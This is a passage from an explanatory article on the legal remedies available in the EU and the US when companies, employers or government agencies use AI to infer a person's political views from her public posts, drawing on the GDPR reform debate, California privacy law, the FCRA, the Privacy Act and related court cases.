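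The other main dispute is about AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), an article from the privacy group that Schrems founded, argues that the October text would make it lawful by default to process personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old posts. The Council of the EU's June draft is more cautious, saying that AI companies may have a legitimate interest "where appropriate" and must still meet the GDPR's other requirements. Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest under Article 6 would not remove Article 9's protection of political views. The June draft adds an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally, but this would not help a company whose purpose is to infer people's politics.

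Some less prominent proposed changes would affect people in Wendy's position. Companies could more easily refuse access requests they considered abusive, which could make it harder for people to find out about their profiles. The Commission also wanted to allow fully automated decisions for contracts even where a human could have made them, though people would keep the right to contest those decisions.

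Business groups think the reform does not go far enough. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called for "bolder action", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would also read any new exemptions narrowly. Schrems, by contrast, told IAPP that the original proposal was a gift to large American technology companies.

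### Inferences in California

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's political activities, among other things. But Gravy had drawn those inferences from the locations of people's phones, and a case about public posts would be much harder to make.

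California gives Wendy more protection. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, covers larger businesses and those that trade in data on many people. It excludes posts that someone has made available to the general public, but its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it drew them from public sources. The business does not have to reveal how its software works. The JD Supra contributor gives companies the same advice. An attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, so the company could still argue that inferences from exempt posts are exempt too.

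Wendy can also tell the company to stop selling the estimate and ask for a correction if it is inaccurate. The ordinary right to deletion is weaker here because it covers data a business collected from her, and the company produced the estimate itself. The state's Delete Act partly fills this gap by letting people send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, who had to start acting on those requests in August 2026.

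California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership but, unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, not political opinions. The JD Supra contributor's description of the new US definitions of sensitive data as Article 9 "plus more" is therefore not quite true of California.

Companies also have a First Amendment argument against limits on profiling. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. A law that banned companies from selling inferences drawn from public posts would probably face a similar challenge.

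### Background reports for employers

If an employer buys the estimate to decide whether to hire Wendy, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, may apply in any state. The Act covers reports that a company supplies about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. In 2011, FTC staff took the view that the Act covered Social Intelligence, a company that searched job applicants' social media for employers.

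The employer must then tell Wendy in writing that it wants a report and get her permission. It must also give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The company that produces the report must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate if she disputes one, usually within 30 days. A company can't always avoid these duties with a disclaimer. Spokeo, which sold profiles of people, told its users not to treat them as background reports, but the FTC found that it had marketed them to recruiters. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012.

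In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the Act did not change.

The Act doesn't apply if the recruiter reads Wendy's posts itself or runs its own software on them. It also doesn't stop the employer from rejecting her because of an accurate report. Federal law doesn't generally prohibit private employers from discriminating based on political opinion, although California and some other states restrict it.

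### Government records of protected speech

When a federal agency buys an estimate of someone's traits from their posts, the Privacy Act of 1974 applies. The Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises their First Amendment rights unless a statute or that person expressly authorises it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

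Agencies rely mainly on that last exception. The immigration agency ICE has a reasonable case for recording threats against its staff, but a much weaker one for keeping a file on somebody who only criticises it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

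Courts disagree on how long the exception lasts. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington decided that an agency may keep a record that was pertinent when the agency collected it. The appeals court for the western states was stricter in *Garris v. FBI* (2019). The FBI had written a memo in 2004 assessing the editors of the website Antiwar.com and had found no threat. The court ordered the FBI to delete the memo because keeping it served no current investigation. Wendy would therefore have a better chance of getting her record deleted if she sued in Sacramento rather than Washington.

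The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents. Visa applicants and foreign students, whose posts the government checks most systematically, can't use it.

### First Amendment challenges to monitoring

Several lawsuits challenge the monitoring itself, or the penalties that follow it, as violations of the First Amendment. In October 2025 three labour unions sued the Departments of State and Homeland Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the unions, alleges on its case page, *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), that the departments use AI to monitor protected speech by noncitizens lawfully in the country. The unions say this has frightened citizens as well as noncitizens and made it harder for the unions to associate with their members (EFF, 2025).

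That second claim matters because of *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of political activity. The plaintiffs objected that the surveillance discouraged people from speaking, but the Court found that this effect alone did not entitle them to sue. The unions can point to harm to their own work. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case on 1 October 2026, EFF (2026) reports. A judge at that stage asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the programme exists as the unions describe it or that it is unlawful.

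In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked a State Department visa ban on foreigners whom it accused of censorship, because the policy had probably targeted people for protected views, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the ban was for foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". But Boasberg found that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation", as Raymond (2026) reports in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*. The ruling limits how the government may punish people for their views, but doesn't stop it from reading their posts.

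ICE's monitoring of public posts has also prompted a First Amendment lawsuit. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*, reports that, according to a document on the monitoring, people can opt out by not posting. The challengers complain that monitoring stops people from posting, so opting out this way would mean accepting the harm they are suing over. The government's view is still understandable, since police officers may read a public noticeboard and an agency that ignored public threats would be negligent.

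Critics of both parties share the concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that in 2021, under President Biden, the US Postal Service tracked right-leaning accounts' posts about protests against lockdowns.

### Where Wendy has no remedy

In May 2023, the Court of Justice decided a case almost identical to Wendy's (C-300/21). The Austrian postal service had used demographic data and an algorithm to estimate which parties Austrians were likely to support, so that it could sell addresses to advertisers. One man was upset that it had linked him to a party he did not support, and claimed €1,000. The Court ruled that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to prove that he had suffered harm, although the harm did not have to be serious. This was more difficult because the service had not passed its estimate of his politics to anyone.

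It can be harder to sue in US federal courts over a false label that stays in a company's files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could seek damages in federal court over the labels.

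A probability is also difficult to correct. If Wendy has never voted Green, "Wendy votes Green" is false, but the company can say that "72% likely to vote Green" accurately reports its software's output. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law protects people too little from conclusions drawn from their data. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them.

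| | If the estimate is right | If the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company in the EU | She can't object to a profile she never learns about. Article 22 may not help if a recruiter considered the estimate among other things. | The company may defend the probability as accurate. She gets no compensation without proof of harm. |
| Company in California | The company may keep using the estimate itself after she stops its sale. | She can ask for a correction, but generally can't sue under the state's privacy law if the company refuses. |
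| Employer anywhere in the US | An employer that gives her the required notices can often reject her for her politics. | She has no right to see or dispute a conclusion that the recruiter reached alone. |
| US federal agency | The agency may keep it if it is pertinent to law enforcement. | To win damages under the Privacy Act, she must prove a wilful violation and financial loss. Distress is not enough. |
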